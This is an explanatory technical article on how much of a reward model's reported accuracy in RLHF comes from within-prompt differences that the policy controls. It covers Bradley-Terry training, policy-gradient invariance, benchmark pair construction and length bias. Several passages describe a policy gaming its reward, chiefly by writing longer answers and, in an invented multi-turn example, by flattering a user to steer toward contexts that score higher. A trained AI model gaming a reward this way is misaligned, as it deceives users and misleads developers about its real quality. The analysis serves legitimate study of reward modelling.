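# How much reward model accuracy comes from within-prompt variation the policy controls

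## What is reward model accuracy, and where can it come from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their output. It suits goals such as helpfulness or good tone, which are hard to write down as rules. The method depends on a reward model, a second model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers usually report a reward model's quality as its agreement with human judgements that were kept out of its training. This agreement is loosely called accuracy. Part of it reflects which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Another part can reflect which prompt someone wrote or who judged the answers, neither of which the language model in training controls.

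### The training pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example exchanges until it answers requests. They then collect human judgements of responses and train the reward model on those judgements. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. During this last step the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation.

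In each round of the last step, the training program draws a prompt x from a dataset, the policy generates one or more responses y, and the reward model computes a score r(x, y) for each. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty on the policy's distance from the starting model keeps it from drifting too far. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

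In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one response. The response has no effect on which prompt comes next, unlike an action in a video game, which changes the situation that follows. The policy controls only the response, so it gains nothing from a score shift that all responses to a prompt share.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to another at the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strengths are exponentials of the scores, the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected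 response y⁻ becomes

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss fits the gap between two scores to the odds that people prefer one response to the other. A gap of zero corresponds to a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction corresponds to an 88% chance and a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13.

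The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 5.2 and 5.0 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 1.0. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), notes this and shifts all scores by one constant so that human-written demonstrations average zero before reinforcement learning starts. The constant fixes the overall level for the dataset but not the level at each prompt, which Bradley-Terry training leaves unconstrained, as *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out.

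The Bradley-Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. In experiments that used another reward model in place of human annotators, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. Training on cross-prompt pairs constrains the level at each prompt, because the two prompts' levels no longer cancel. However, the common practice is to compare responses to the same prompt.

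Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs of responses to one prompt in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark that uses this measure. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the reward model is correct if it scores the chosen response higher. Random scores would be correct 50% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100%. Lambert and colleagues put it between 60 and 70% on older preference test sets, because the annotators disagree with one another.

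### Ratings, reactions and pointwise agreement

Other datasets label one response at a time, with labels such as a star rating, a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, or a thumbs up or down. A reward model for such data predicts the label directly, using regression for numeric labels and classification for binary ones. The usual test is pointwise agreement, which measures how well scores match ratings across all prompt-response items pooled. Researchers report it as a correlation, as root mean squared error (RMSE, the typical size of the error), or as AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn item with a positive label scores higher than a randomly drawn item with a negative one. The two items compared in AUC normally come from different prompts.

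Changing the loss matters as much as changing the test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error over a group of responses to one prompt into the error in the differences among the responses and the squared gap between the group's mean score and its mean rating. A regression model can therefore lower its loss by learning which prompts tend to get good ratings, even if it learns nothing about which response is better.

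Preferences and ratings of the same responses mostly agree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale and then choose between them, with no option to call a tie. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings. Preference pairs record many small within-prompt differences that a coarse rating scale loses.

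User reactions raise a harder problem, because each one usually comes from a different conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a chatbot message would receive a heart reaction. It reached an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations. But users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and hearts are more common in some kinds of chat, such as bonding with the AI. Some of that 0.85 could therefore come from recognising a friendly goodbye in the user's own message. Han and colleagues note that positive feedback may stem from the user's prompts or from earlier responses.

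One experiment tested whether single labels can teach a model to rank responses. One response was kept at random from each pair in a public preference dataset and labelled 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single responses came within 3% of the preference accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model trained on full pairs. The result is encouraging, but because the pick was random, the prompt carried no information about the label, and the classifier could learn only from the response. This removes the difficulty at issue, since in a live product the prompt may also help predict whether a response gets a heart.

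The two kinds of test can also rank reward models differently. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, inferred users' satisfaction from their follow-up messages and used these labels to train a reward model on about 186,000 responses. On 948 held-out responses, their model had a clearly higher AUC than conventional models trained on preference pairs. But on RewardBench, its larger version scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight conventional models in their comparison. Some of the AUC advantage may arise because the test labels were produced by the same procedure as the training labels.

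### The parts of a score

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, offers a way to keep these sources apart. It writes each observed score as a sum of effects and estimates how much each effect varies. For rater j judging response y to prompt x, a version suited to RLHF is

score = μ + a(x) + b(j) + q(x, y) + d(x, y, j) + ε.

| Term | Meaning | Can the policy influence it? |
|---|---|---|
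| μ | Overall mean | No |
| a(x) | Prompt offset: the part that all responses to a prompt share | No |
| b(j) | Rater offset: how much higher or lower one rater scores everything than the average rater does | No |
| q(x, y) | Response part: how far a response stands above or below other responses to the same prompt, for the average rater | Yes |
| d(x, y, j) | Rater-by-response effect: one rater's departure from the average rater over which response is better | Only with information about the rater |
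| ε | Noise: what would change if the same rater judged the same response again | No |

The prompt offset is an average over a fixed set of responses. If the set weren't fixed, a policy that improved all its answers to a prompt would seem to have raised the offset, when it had actually moved to responses with a higher q. A rater may also mark down every answer on one topic. That effect depends on both the rater and the prompt, but all responses to the prompt share it, so for the policy it works like an offset.

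A human rating contains all six terms. A reward model normally receives the prompt and the response but no information about the rater, so its score has only an overall mean, a prompt offset and a response part, whose values may differ from the human ones. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, the error is in its response part, and the policy can raise its score by writing longer answers just as it can by writing better ones.

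The rater-by-response effect is a borderline case because the policy picks the response but not the person who will judge it. The effect averages to zero over all raters by definition, but a policy that knew something about the user could use it. Measuring it also takes some care. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies a similar formula to benchmarks that use language models as judges, uses three runs because a single run cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise.

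The main distinction in this theory is between effects that shift scores together and effects that change their order. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, Kishore (2026) computes one reliability coefficient for rankings and another for absolute levels. The coefficient for rankings counts only reordering effects as error, while the coefficient for absolute levels also counts the shifts. In simulated ratings of 120 answers to one writing task, a single rating had a reliability of 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute level.

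Real ratings show the same split. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) adjusted a reward model's predictions to 1,394 individual raters on a 0 to 100 scale, giving each rater an offset and a slope because some spread their scores more widely than others. RMSE fell by 8.58% compared with using one adjustment for all raters. Pairwise accuracy, which compares two responses for one rater, stayed at 0.6834 and so reflected none of that improvement.

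### An example with four responses

The two kinds of metric can differ widely. In a small example, prompt A is an easy request, prompt B is a hard one, and each has two responses.

| Prompt | Response | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The reward model ranks both pairs wrongly, so its pairwise accuracy is zero, even though the correlation between score and quality over the four items is about 0.98, which most people would consider excellent. Using it to pick the better response to each prompt would give qualities of 0.8 and 0.2, an average of 0.50, while choosing at random would give 0.55 on average.

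The 0.98 reflects a covariance between score and quality of 0.595 over the four items. This covariance is the sum of a between-prompt part, +0.600, and a within-prompt part, −0.005. The between-prompt part is computed from the prompt averages (5.1 and 1.1 for score, 0.85 and 0.25 for quality). The reward model has learned that answers to A are better than answers to B, and this far outweighs its mistakes in comparing answers to the same prompt.

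Simpson's paradox is the reversal of an association between pooled data and its subgroups, and the ecological fallacy is the error of reading a group-level association as an individual-level one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applies both ideas to language models that score responses. Its example is milder than the invented one. Across 5,000 prompts, the judge's correlation with reference labels was 0.47 in the pooled data and 0.27 within prompts.

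A reward model can also fail a pointwise test while ranking the responses to each prompt correctly. Suppose a second reward model gives the two responses to A scores of 1.2 and 1.0, and the two responses to B scores of 5.2 and 5.0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but its pooled correlation is about −0.98.

### The question for each metric

To find how much pointwise agreement comes from within-prompt variation, one can remove the prompt and rater offsets from both the scores and the ratings, then check how much of the reported correlation, AUC or reduction in RMSE remains. In the four-response example, the correlation within prompts is −1, so no useful agreement remains.

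The offsets cancel in pairwise accuracy if the same rater judged both responses. If two raters scored one response each and their scores determined the preference, a strict rater could still make the better response lose. Otherwise, all accuracy above 50% comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The policy does not necessarily produce those differences. Some RewardBench pairs compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and two samples from a single policy may never differ that much. The question here is how much of the accuracy holds for on-policy responses, which are sampled from the policy in training, and for preferences that raters share.

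## Why can a policy not gain from a score shift shared by all responses to a prompt?

Suppose a developer changes a reward model so that every response to a prompt x scores c(x) points higher than before:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The amount c(x) may differ between prompts, but it does not depend on the response. Policy training maximises the average score over the dataset's prompts and the policy's responses, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under r′, this objective rises by the average of c(x) over the dataset. The policy does not affect that average, so the objective rises by the same amount for every policy and their ranking does not change.

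The argument applies to every policy, including suboptimal ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes can be made to a reward function without affecting its various uses. They note that practical algorithms may not find the best policy, so it is prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt preserves this ranking.

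*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions lead to the same behaviour in each procedure below, for slightly different reasons.

### Best-of-n

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, c(x) appears in both scores and drops out of the difference:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

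Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change their order, so best-of-n returns the same response. Pairwise accuracy also stays the same, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, although a selection that pools responses to many prompts can change.

Shifting all of a prompt's scores equally can greatly change the pooled correlation. In the earlier four-response example, subtracting 4 points from both scores for prompt A leaves each prompt with scores of 1.0 and 1.2. The correlation with true quality falls from 0.98 to −0.16, but best-of-2 still picks the worse response to each prompt.

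### The expected policy gradient

Policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for the reinforcement learning step, sample a response and compute the gradient of its log-probability. This gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that response more likely. The algorithm multiplies it by the score, so that high-scoring responses get a stronger push. For one prompt, the average update is

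g = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, and E is the average over its responses. Replacing r with r′ adds c(x) · E[∇log π(y | x)]. That extra term is zero:

E[∇log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The second step holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity. The last two steps hold because the probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the parameters are. A policy cannot make all its responses more likely at once, so a score shift shared by all of them adds nothing to the expected gradient. Lambert uses the same identity to show that subtracting a baseline, a reference level that does not depend on the response, does not change the expected gradient.

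Take a policy with two possible responses, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability of the better response at p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for the better response and −p for the worse one, so at p = 0.5 the two gradients are +0.5 and −0.5. The average update is

0.5 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0 × −0.5) = 0.25.

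With 5 added to both rewards, it is

0.5 × (6 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (5 × −0.5) = 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The penalty in RLHF is usually a multiple β of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π_ref, normally the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. For one prompt, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

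The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues begins by defining a candidate policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The normalizer Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

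Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β). The factor appears in the numerator of π* and in every term of Z(x), so it cancels. The table gives a worked example with the same two rewards, 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities, and β = 1.

| Quantity | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 6 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response: 0.5 × exp(reward) | 1.359 | 201.714 |
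| Worse response: 0.5 × exp(reward) | 0.500 | 74.207 |
| Normalizer Z | 1.859 | 275.921 |
| Optimal probability of the better response | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Best achievable objective, log Z | 0.620 | 5.620 |

The objective rises by 5, but the policy stays the same. For the same reason, a higher average reward on one set of prompts than on another is not evidence that the policy has learned more from the first set.

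### Pairwise training never fixes the offset

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so its derivative with respect to the offset c(x) is zero, and no number of same-prompt pairs can raise or lower it. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same result for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings.

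Comparisons between responses to different prompts do constrain the offset. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people compare complete episodes from all possible starting points, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, unlimited data determine every episode's total reward up to one constant for the whole dataset. Same-prompt comparisons leave one free constant for each prompt.

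A trained reward model still gives each prompt some overall score level, and that level need not be random. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged the scores for each prompt and language model. It then predicted each average from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a numerical representation of the prompt's text. For one Bradley-Terry reward model, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on the language model. Within single categories such as coding or mathematics, the figure ranged from 19% to 50%.

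These averages mix the unidentified offset with how well each language model handles the prompt, so they do not isolate c(x). But they show that the level follows a pattern the loss does not require. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they label speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may bias the reward model towards a single scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also score low whatever the prompt.

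Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, which selects the one reward function in each equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1. In the two-response example, the rewards become 0.380 and −0.620. Their difference is still 1, but the normalization now sets their level, so the level contains no information about whether answers to this prompt are good.

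### Noise in finite batches

The expected gradient averages over all possible responses, but a training step uses only a few samples. In the two-response example at p = 0.5, a single sample gives an update of either 0.5 or 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. With an offset of 5, the update is either 3 or −2.5. The mean is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 2.75, eleven times as large, so it takes 121 samples to average the noise down to its former level. If the sample is the worse response, the update now makes that response more likely.

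Developers therefore subtract a baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the prompt's expected reward as the baseline that minimises variance, which is true in some cases but not in general. In the example at p = 0.5, subtracting the expected reward of 0.5 from both rewards makes the update 0.25 for either sample, which removes the noise. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives the exact formula for a constant baseline, which weights each reward by the squared size of its gradient. At p = 0.9, the expected reward is 0.9 but the best baseline is 0.1. Subtracting 0.9 leaves a standard deviation of 0.24, while subtracting nothing leaves 0.03. With an offset of 5, subtracting nothing would leave 1.53, so the expected reward is a sensible baseline mainly when the offset is large.

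Subtracting one average for the whole batch removes only the level that all prompts share. *BASIS* (2026) warns that such a baseline may poorly match each prompt's own value. Estimating a separate level for each prompt normally takes several responses per prompt, so the same total number of responses covers fewer prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) measured the effect of this tradeoff by holding the total number of responses fixed and computing the baselines beforehand from separate samples. The gradient was consistently noisier with eight responses per prompt than with one, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

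### Samples from an older policy

The proof for the policy gradient also assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a mismatch as inevitable in practical systems, where one copy of the model generates responses while another learns from them. Lambert adds that algorithms commonly take up to four gradient steps on a batch, so even a policy that matches at the first step has changed by the second.

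Suppose the learning policy gives the two responses equal probability, but the older copy that generates them produces the better one only 40% of the time. The average gradient of the log-probability is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.1 instead of zero. The rewards of 1 and 0 contribute an average update of 0.2, and adding an offset of 5 to both rewards contributes 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. The total is −0.3, so training makes the better response less likely. A positive offset pushes the learning policy towards the responses the older copy tends to produce, whether or not they are better.

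The two main repairs are importance sampling and score centering. Importance sampling multiplies each update by the ratio of the response's probability under the learning policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This restores the average of 0.25 in the example, but many algorithms cap the ratios for stability, and capped ratios no longer cancel the offset exactly. Score centering, which Lambert also derives, subtracts the −0.1 from each gradient before multiplying by the reward. The average update is then 0.24 with or without the offset. The offset distorts the path of training but doesn't change the objective.

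### Conversations and agent tasks

In standard RLHF, the dataset supplies the prompt. When there are several turns, only the opening prompt is beyond the policy's control. The policy's first answer in a conversation influences what the user writes next, and an agent's first command influences the files and error messages it deals with later. If the reward model scores every turn, the policy can raise a term that depends on the context at a later turn by steering towards favourable contexts.

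In an invented example, a user asks for comments on an essay. A thorough answer is worth 1.0 and leads to a difficult follow-up question. A flattering answer is worth 0.6 and leads to a cheerful message, and the reward model scores every reply to a cheerful message 2 points higher. Without those 2 points, the reply to the user's second message is worth 0.5 in both cases.

| First answer | First turn | Second turn | Context term | Total |
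|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.1 |

With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the optimal policy flatters 40% of the time without the context term and 83% of the time with it. If the cheerful message had come from a dataset of logged conversations, and only the next reply were being trained, the same 2 points would have cancelled. Whether a term counts as an offset therefore depends on the training setup as well as the reward model.

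Such a term would be harmless if it were added through potential shaping, a method from 1999 that Skalse and colleagues extend. The method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from context s to context s′, where Φ is any function of the context that equals zero at the end and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting context. A prompt offset is the one-step case, with c(x) = −Φ(x). In a longer episode, a bonus for being in a context does no harm if an equal amount is deducted from the reward for the step that led there. Deducting 2 points from the flattering first answer would lower its total to 1.1, below the thorough answer's 1.5.

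Baselines are easy to confuse with such terms. *Stable Asynchrony* notes that a baseline may depend on the prompt and all the text so far, but not on the token being chosen. A baseline affects only the update for the current token, which cannot change the text before it. A reward that depends on the same text also affects the updates for the earlier tokens that produced it.

A developer may want the policy to steer towards better contexts, such as ones in which the user's problem is solved. But ordinary preference data do not determine the reward terms that depend only on context. In the Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, each transcript ends with two alternative responses to the same conversation. Bradley-Terry training on such pairs leaves a free constant for every context, and multi-turn training then optimises those constants along with the rest of the reward.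 Comparing whole conversations that share only their opening prompt would constrain the constants, because the later contexts would differ between the two sides.

### Interactions are not offsets

A score can depend heavily on the prompt and still be fully usable. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to short and detailed answers:

| Prompt | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | 3 | 1 |
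| "How do vaccines work?" | 1 | 3 |

Both prompts average 2, so their offsets are equal, and neither kind of answer is better overall because each also averages 2. All the variation comes from the interaction, meaning that the effect of answer length depends on the prompt. A policy can use all of it by answering the first question briefly and the second at length, which raises its average score from 2 to 3. In the earlier decomposition, this variation belongs to the response part q(x, y). An analyst who removed everything that varied with the prompt, instead of only each prompt's average, would remove this variation too.

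Unlike adding an offset, multiplying all of a prompt's scores by a positive number can change the KL-regularized optimum, because it widens or narrows the gaps between scores. For example, doubling rewards of 1 and 0 raises the optimal probability of the better response from 0.731 to 0.881, the same effect as halving β for that prompt. Best-of-n and pairwise accuracy stay the same.

An offset can turn into an interaction if a later step transforms the score. For example, some developers might pass scores through the logistic function σ to keep them between 0 and 1. Scores of 1 and 0 then become 0.731 and 0.500, a gap of 0.231. With an offset of 5, the same scores start as 6 and 5 and become 0.998 and 0.993, a gap of about 0.004. The offset c(x) cancels only if it is still simply added to the score when the score reaches the policy update.

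## What can a reward model use to win comparisons within one prompt?

Pairwise accuracy depends on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so the prompt offset cancels. But a response can outscore another for reasons other than fitting the request better, such as being longer, having more headings, or reading like the work of a stronger model. How much these cues can contribute to accuracy depends on how a benchmark's developers built the pairs.

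### How benchmarks build their pairs

The four main sections of RewardBench contain 2,985 pairs. A fifth section adds test sets from older preference datasets.

| Section | Pairs | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or with a high rating | From a weaker model, or with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | In most pairs, looks good but misses the instruction |
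| Safety | 740 | Refusal (490 pairs) or helpful answer (250 pairs) | The opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Human solution to a maths problem, or correct code | Wrong solution from a language model, or code with a bug |

A reward model can win some of these comparisons without using the prompt. In the Safety section, a model that always preferred refusals would score 66%. Some models come close to doing this. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which Lambert and colleagues tested as a reward model, preferred the refusal for 93% of dangerous requests, but preferred the helpful answer for only 41.6% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. UltraRM-13B had the opposite tendency, preferring the refusal for 18% of the dangerous requests and the helpful answer for 94.8% of the harmless ones. In the maths pairs, a model could pick out the correct solution from signs that a human wrote it. The code pairs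 often differ by only one or two tokens, which leaves little room for such cues.

Most Chat Hard pairs come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set designed to fool language models that act as judges. The two responses in a pair have a similar style, but the rejected one is about a slightly different subject. Starling-RM-34B chose correctly in 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but in only 31.3% of the 134 pairs where the rejected response answers a similar prompt. Chance would give 50%, so something in the wrong responses must have raised their scores.

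Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the comparisons harder. For most of the 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations and were previously unreleased. Each domain has its own way of producing wrong answers:

- **Factuality:** Some wrong answers come from models instructed to make subtle errors. A response enters the benchmark only if two language models agree on whether it is accurate.
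- **Precise instruction following:** Each prompt includes a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, and a program checks which responses satisfy it.
- **Focus:** A language model slightly rewrites the prompt, and the answers to the rewritten prompt become the wrong answers to the original.
- **Ties:** Questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several correct answers. The score depends on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

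The remaining domains are mathematics and safety. Even the Ties score uses only differences within a prompt, so the offset cancels there too.

### Binary labels and the mix of easy and hard prompts

Landesberg argues that binary preference labels can hide the same problem as pooled correlations. Let J be 1 if the judge prefers the first of two listed responses and 0 otherwise, let O be the same for the reference label, and let X be the prompt. The law of total covariance then gives

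Cov(J, O) = Cov(E[J | X], E[O | X]) + E[Cov(J, O | X)].

The first term measures agreement between prompts, and the second measures agreement within them. Landesberg concludes that the first term can make aggregate agreement look strong even when the ordering within prompts is poor.

The identity is correct, but the size of each term depends on the order in which the dataset lists the responses. If the order is random, the first response has a 50% chance of being the better one, so both conditional averages are ½ for every prompt and the between-prompt term is zero. Accuracy then equals ½ plus twice the within-prompt term, so all accuracy above 50% comes from that term.

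Putting the responses in a fixed order can change the split between the between-prompt and within-prompt terms without changing any judgement. Suppose model A's response always comes before model B's. A's response is better for 90% of coding prompts and 10% of poetry prompts, and the two types are equally common. A judge that always picks A for code and B for poetry is right 90% of the time. With X as the prompt type, the between-prompt term is 0.2 and the within-prompt term is zero. Shuffling the order of the responses swaps the two values, but accuracy is still 90%. The prompt offset has no effect in either case.

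Landesberg's other point, that easy prompts can inflate the average, still holds with random ordering. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 87% on a test set with 80% easy pairs and 63% on one with 20% easy pairs. The accuracy of Landesberg's judge varied similarly, from 66.3% on pairs with small quality gaps to 94.1% on pairs with large ones.

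Landesberg overstates the case in saying that hard prompts determine the benefit of best-of-n. When choosing between two responses, the average gain over a random choice is the quality gap times the accuracy above 50%. For an easy comparison with 95% accuracy and a gap of 0.5, the gain is 0.225. For a hard one with 55% accuracy and a gap of 0.05, it is 0.0025. Accuracy on easy comparisons is therefore valuable if the policy's own samples differ in quality as much as the easy pairs do, but otherwise it is a misleading guide to the benefit.

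### Preferences that do not depend on the prompt

In most preference datasets, each pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can lower the Bradley-Terry loss by judging the responses without using the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much this happens by splitting the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same under every prompt, and a prompt-related part.

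The prompt-free gap is the number δ for which

average over prompts of σ( Δr(x) − δ ) = ½,

where Δr(x) is the score gap between the two responses when the reward model reads them after prompt x. Once δ has been subtracted, the reward model has no average preference between the responses, and what remains of the gap under a given prompt is the prompt-related part. Mao and colleagues derive this condition by requiring that the prompt-related preference share no information with the average preference over prompts. They find δ by binary search, raising it when the average is above ½ and lowering it when the average is below. This requires no additional model.

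Averaging the rewards would give too much weight to rare extremes. In one of their examples, response 1 scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and zero on the rest, while response 2 scores zero on those prompts and 1 on the others. Response 1's average reward is about 1,000 times higher, although response 2 scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. The formula above gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 in favour of response 2.

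The average should weight each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses. These probabilities are unknown for most datasets, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among other prompts. The measured split between the prompt-free and prompt-related gaps therefore depends partly on the weight the researcher chooses. Suppose a pair has a gap of 3 under its own prompt and 1 under every other prompt. If the original prompt has a weight of one half, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt-related gap is 1. If it has all the weight, the prompt-free gap is 3 and the prompt-related gap is 0.

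Mao and colleagues also paired responses with randomly chosen prompts and scored them with the existing reward model QRM-Llama3-8B. On two datasets from its training, the score gaps stayed centred on their original values. The new prompts' offsets do not affect this test, because they cancel within each gap. Offsets would affect a test that compared one response's score under its own prompt x with its score under another prompt x′. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding an offset c to the scores changes the difference between those two scores by c(x) − c(x′).

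A large prompt-free gap can be legitimate. Code that does not run is worse than working code for almost any request that could have produced both. Many responses also restate the question, so a reward model can partly infer the prompt from the response. Mao and colleagues nevertheless treat large prompt-free gaps as prejudice, and they designed their training method to limit them. At each step, the method sorts pairs into two groups by prompt-free gap, updates on the group with smaller gaps, and puts the rest back for possible later use.

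They tested the method on two altered versions of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). In one, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. For the other, they took half of the original pairs and added copies with the preference reversed. The prompt in each copy ended with an instruction to make the answer as short or as long as possible, whichever justified the reversal. They also trained larger models on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs.

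| Training data | Base model | RewardBench, ordinary training | RewardBench, prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, longer response usually preferred | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with reversed copies | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 general pairs | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 general pairs | Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |

The reversed copies provide the clearest evidence that a reward model can ignore the prompt. A model that used the added instructions could have learned from both the originals and the copies without conflict. But ordinary training produced a strong preference, independent of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected, and accuracy fell below the 52.0% achieved with the original pairs alone. Prioritised training recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

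The results on ordinary data are harder to interpret. Pairs with small prompt-free gaps often have small total gaps too, so some of the improvement may come from training more on difficult pairs. However, the effect on policies suggests that length played a part. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, correcting for response length lowered the win rate of best-of-32 selection from 45.1% to 35.8% with the ordinary reward model, but only from 48.3% to 44.7% with the prioritised one.

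Developers could also design a benchmark on which a reward model can't beat chance without using the prompt. Suppose they took four responses and wrote a prompt to suit each, so that every response was the best answer to one prompt. A score based only on the response would rank the four identically under all four prompts. For any two responses, it would be right under the prompt written for one and wrong under the prompt written for the other, so its accuracy would be exactly 50%.

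### Length, format and authorship

Researchers can find out how much a cue could contribute to accuracy by predicting the preferred response from that cue alone. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) did this for length by always choosing the longer response, which was correct slightly more than 50% of the time on every dataset in the study.

Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's reliance on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore splits the test set by whether the preferred response is the longer or the shorter one. Suppose the longer response is preferred in 60% of pairs, and a reward model is right on 90% of those pairs but only 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 74%, even though it does no better than guessing when the shorter response is preferred.

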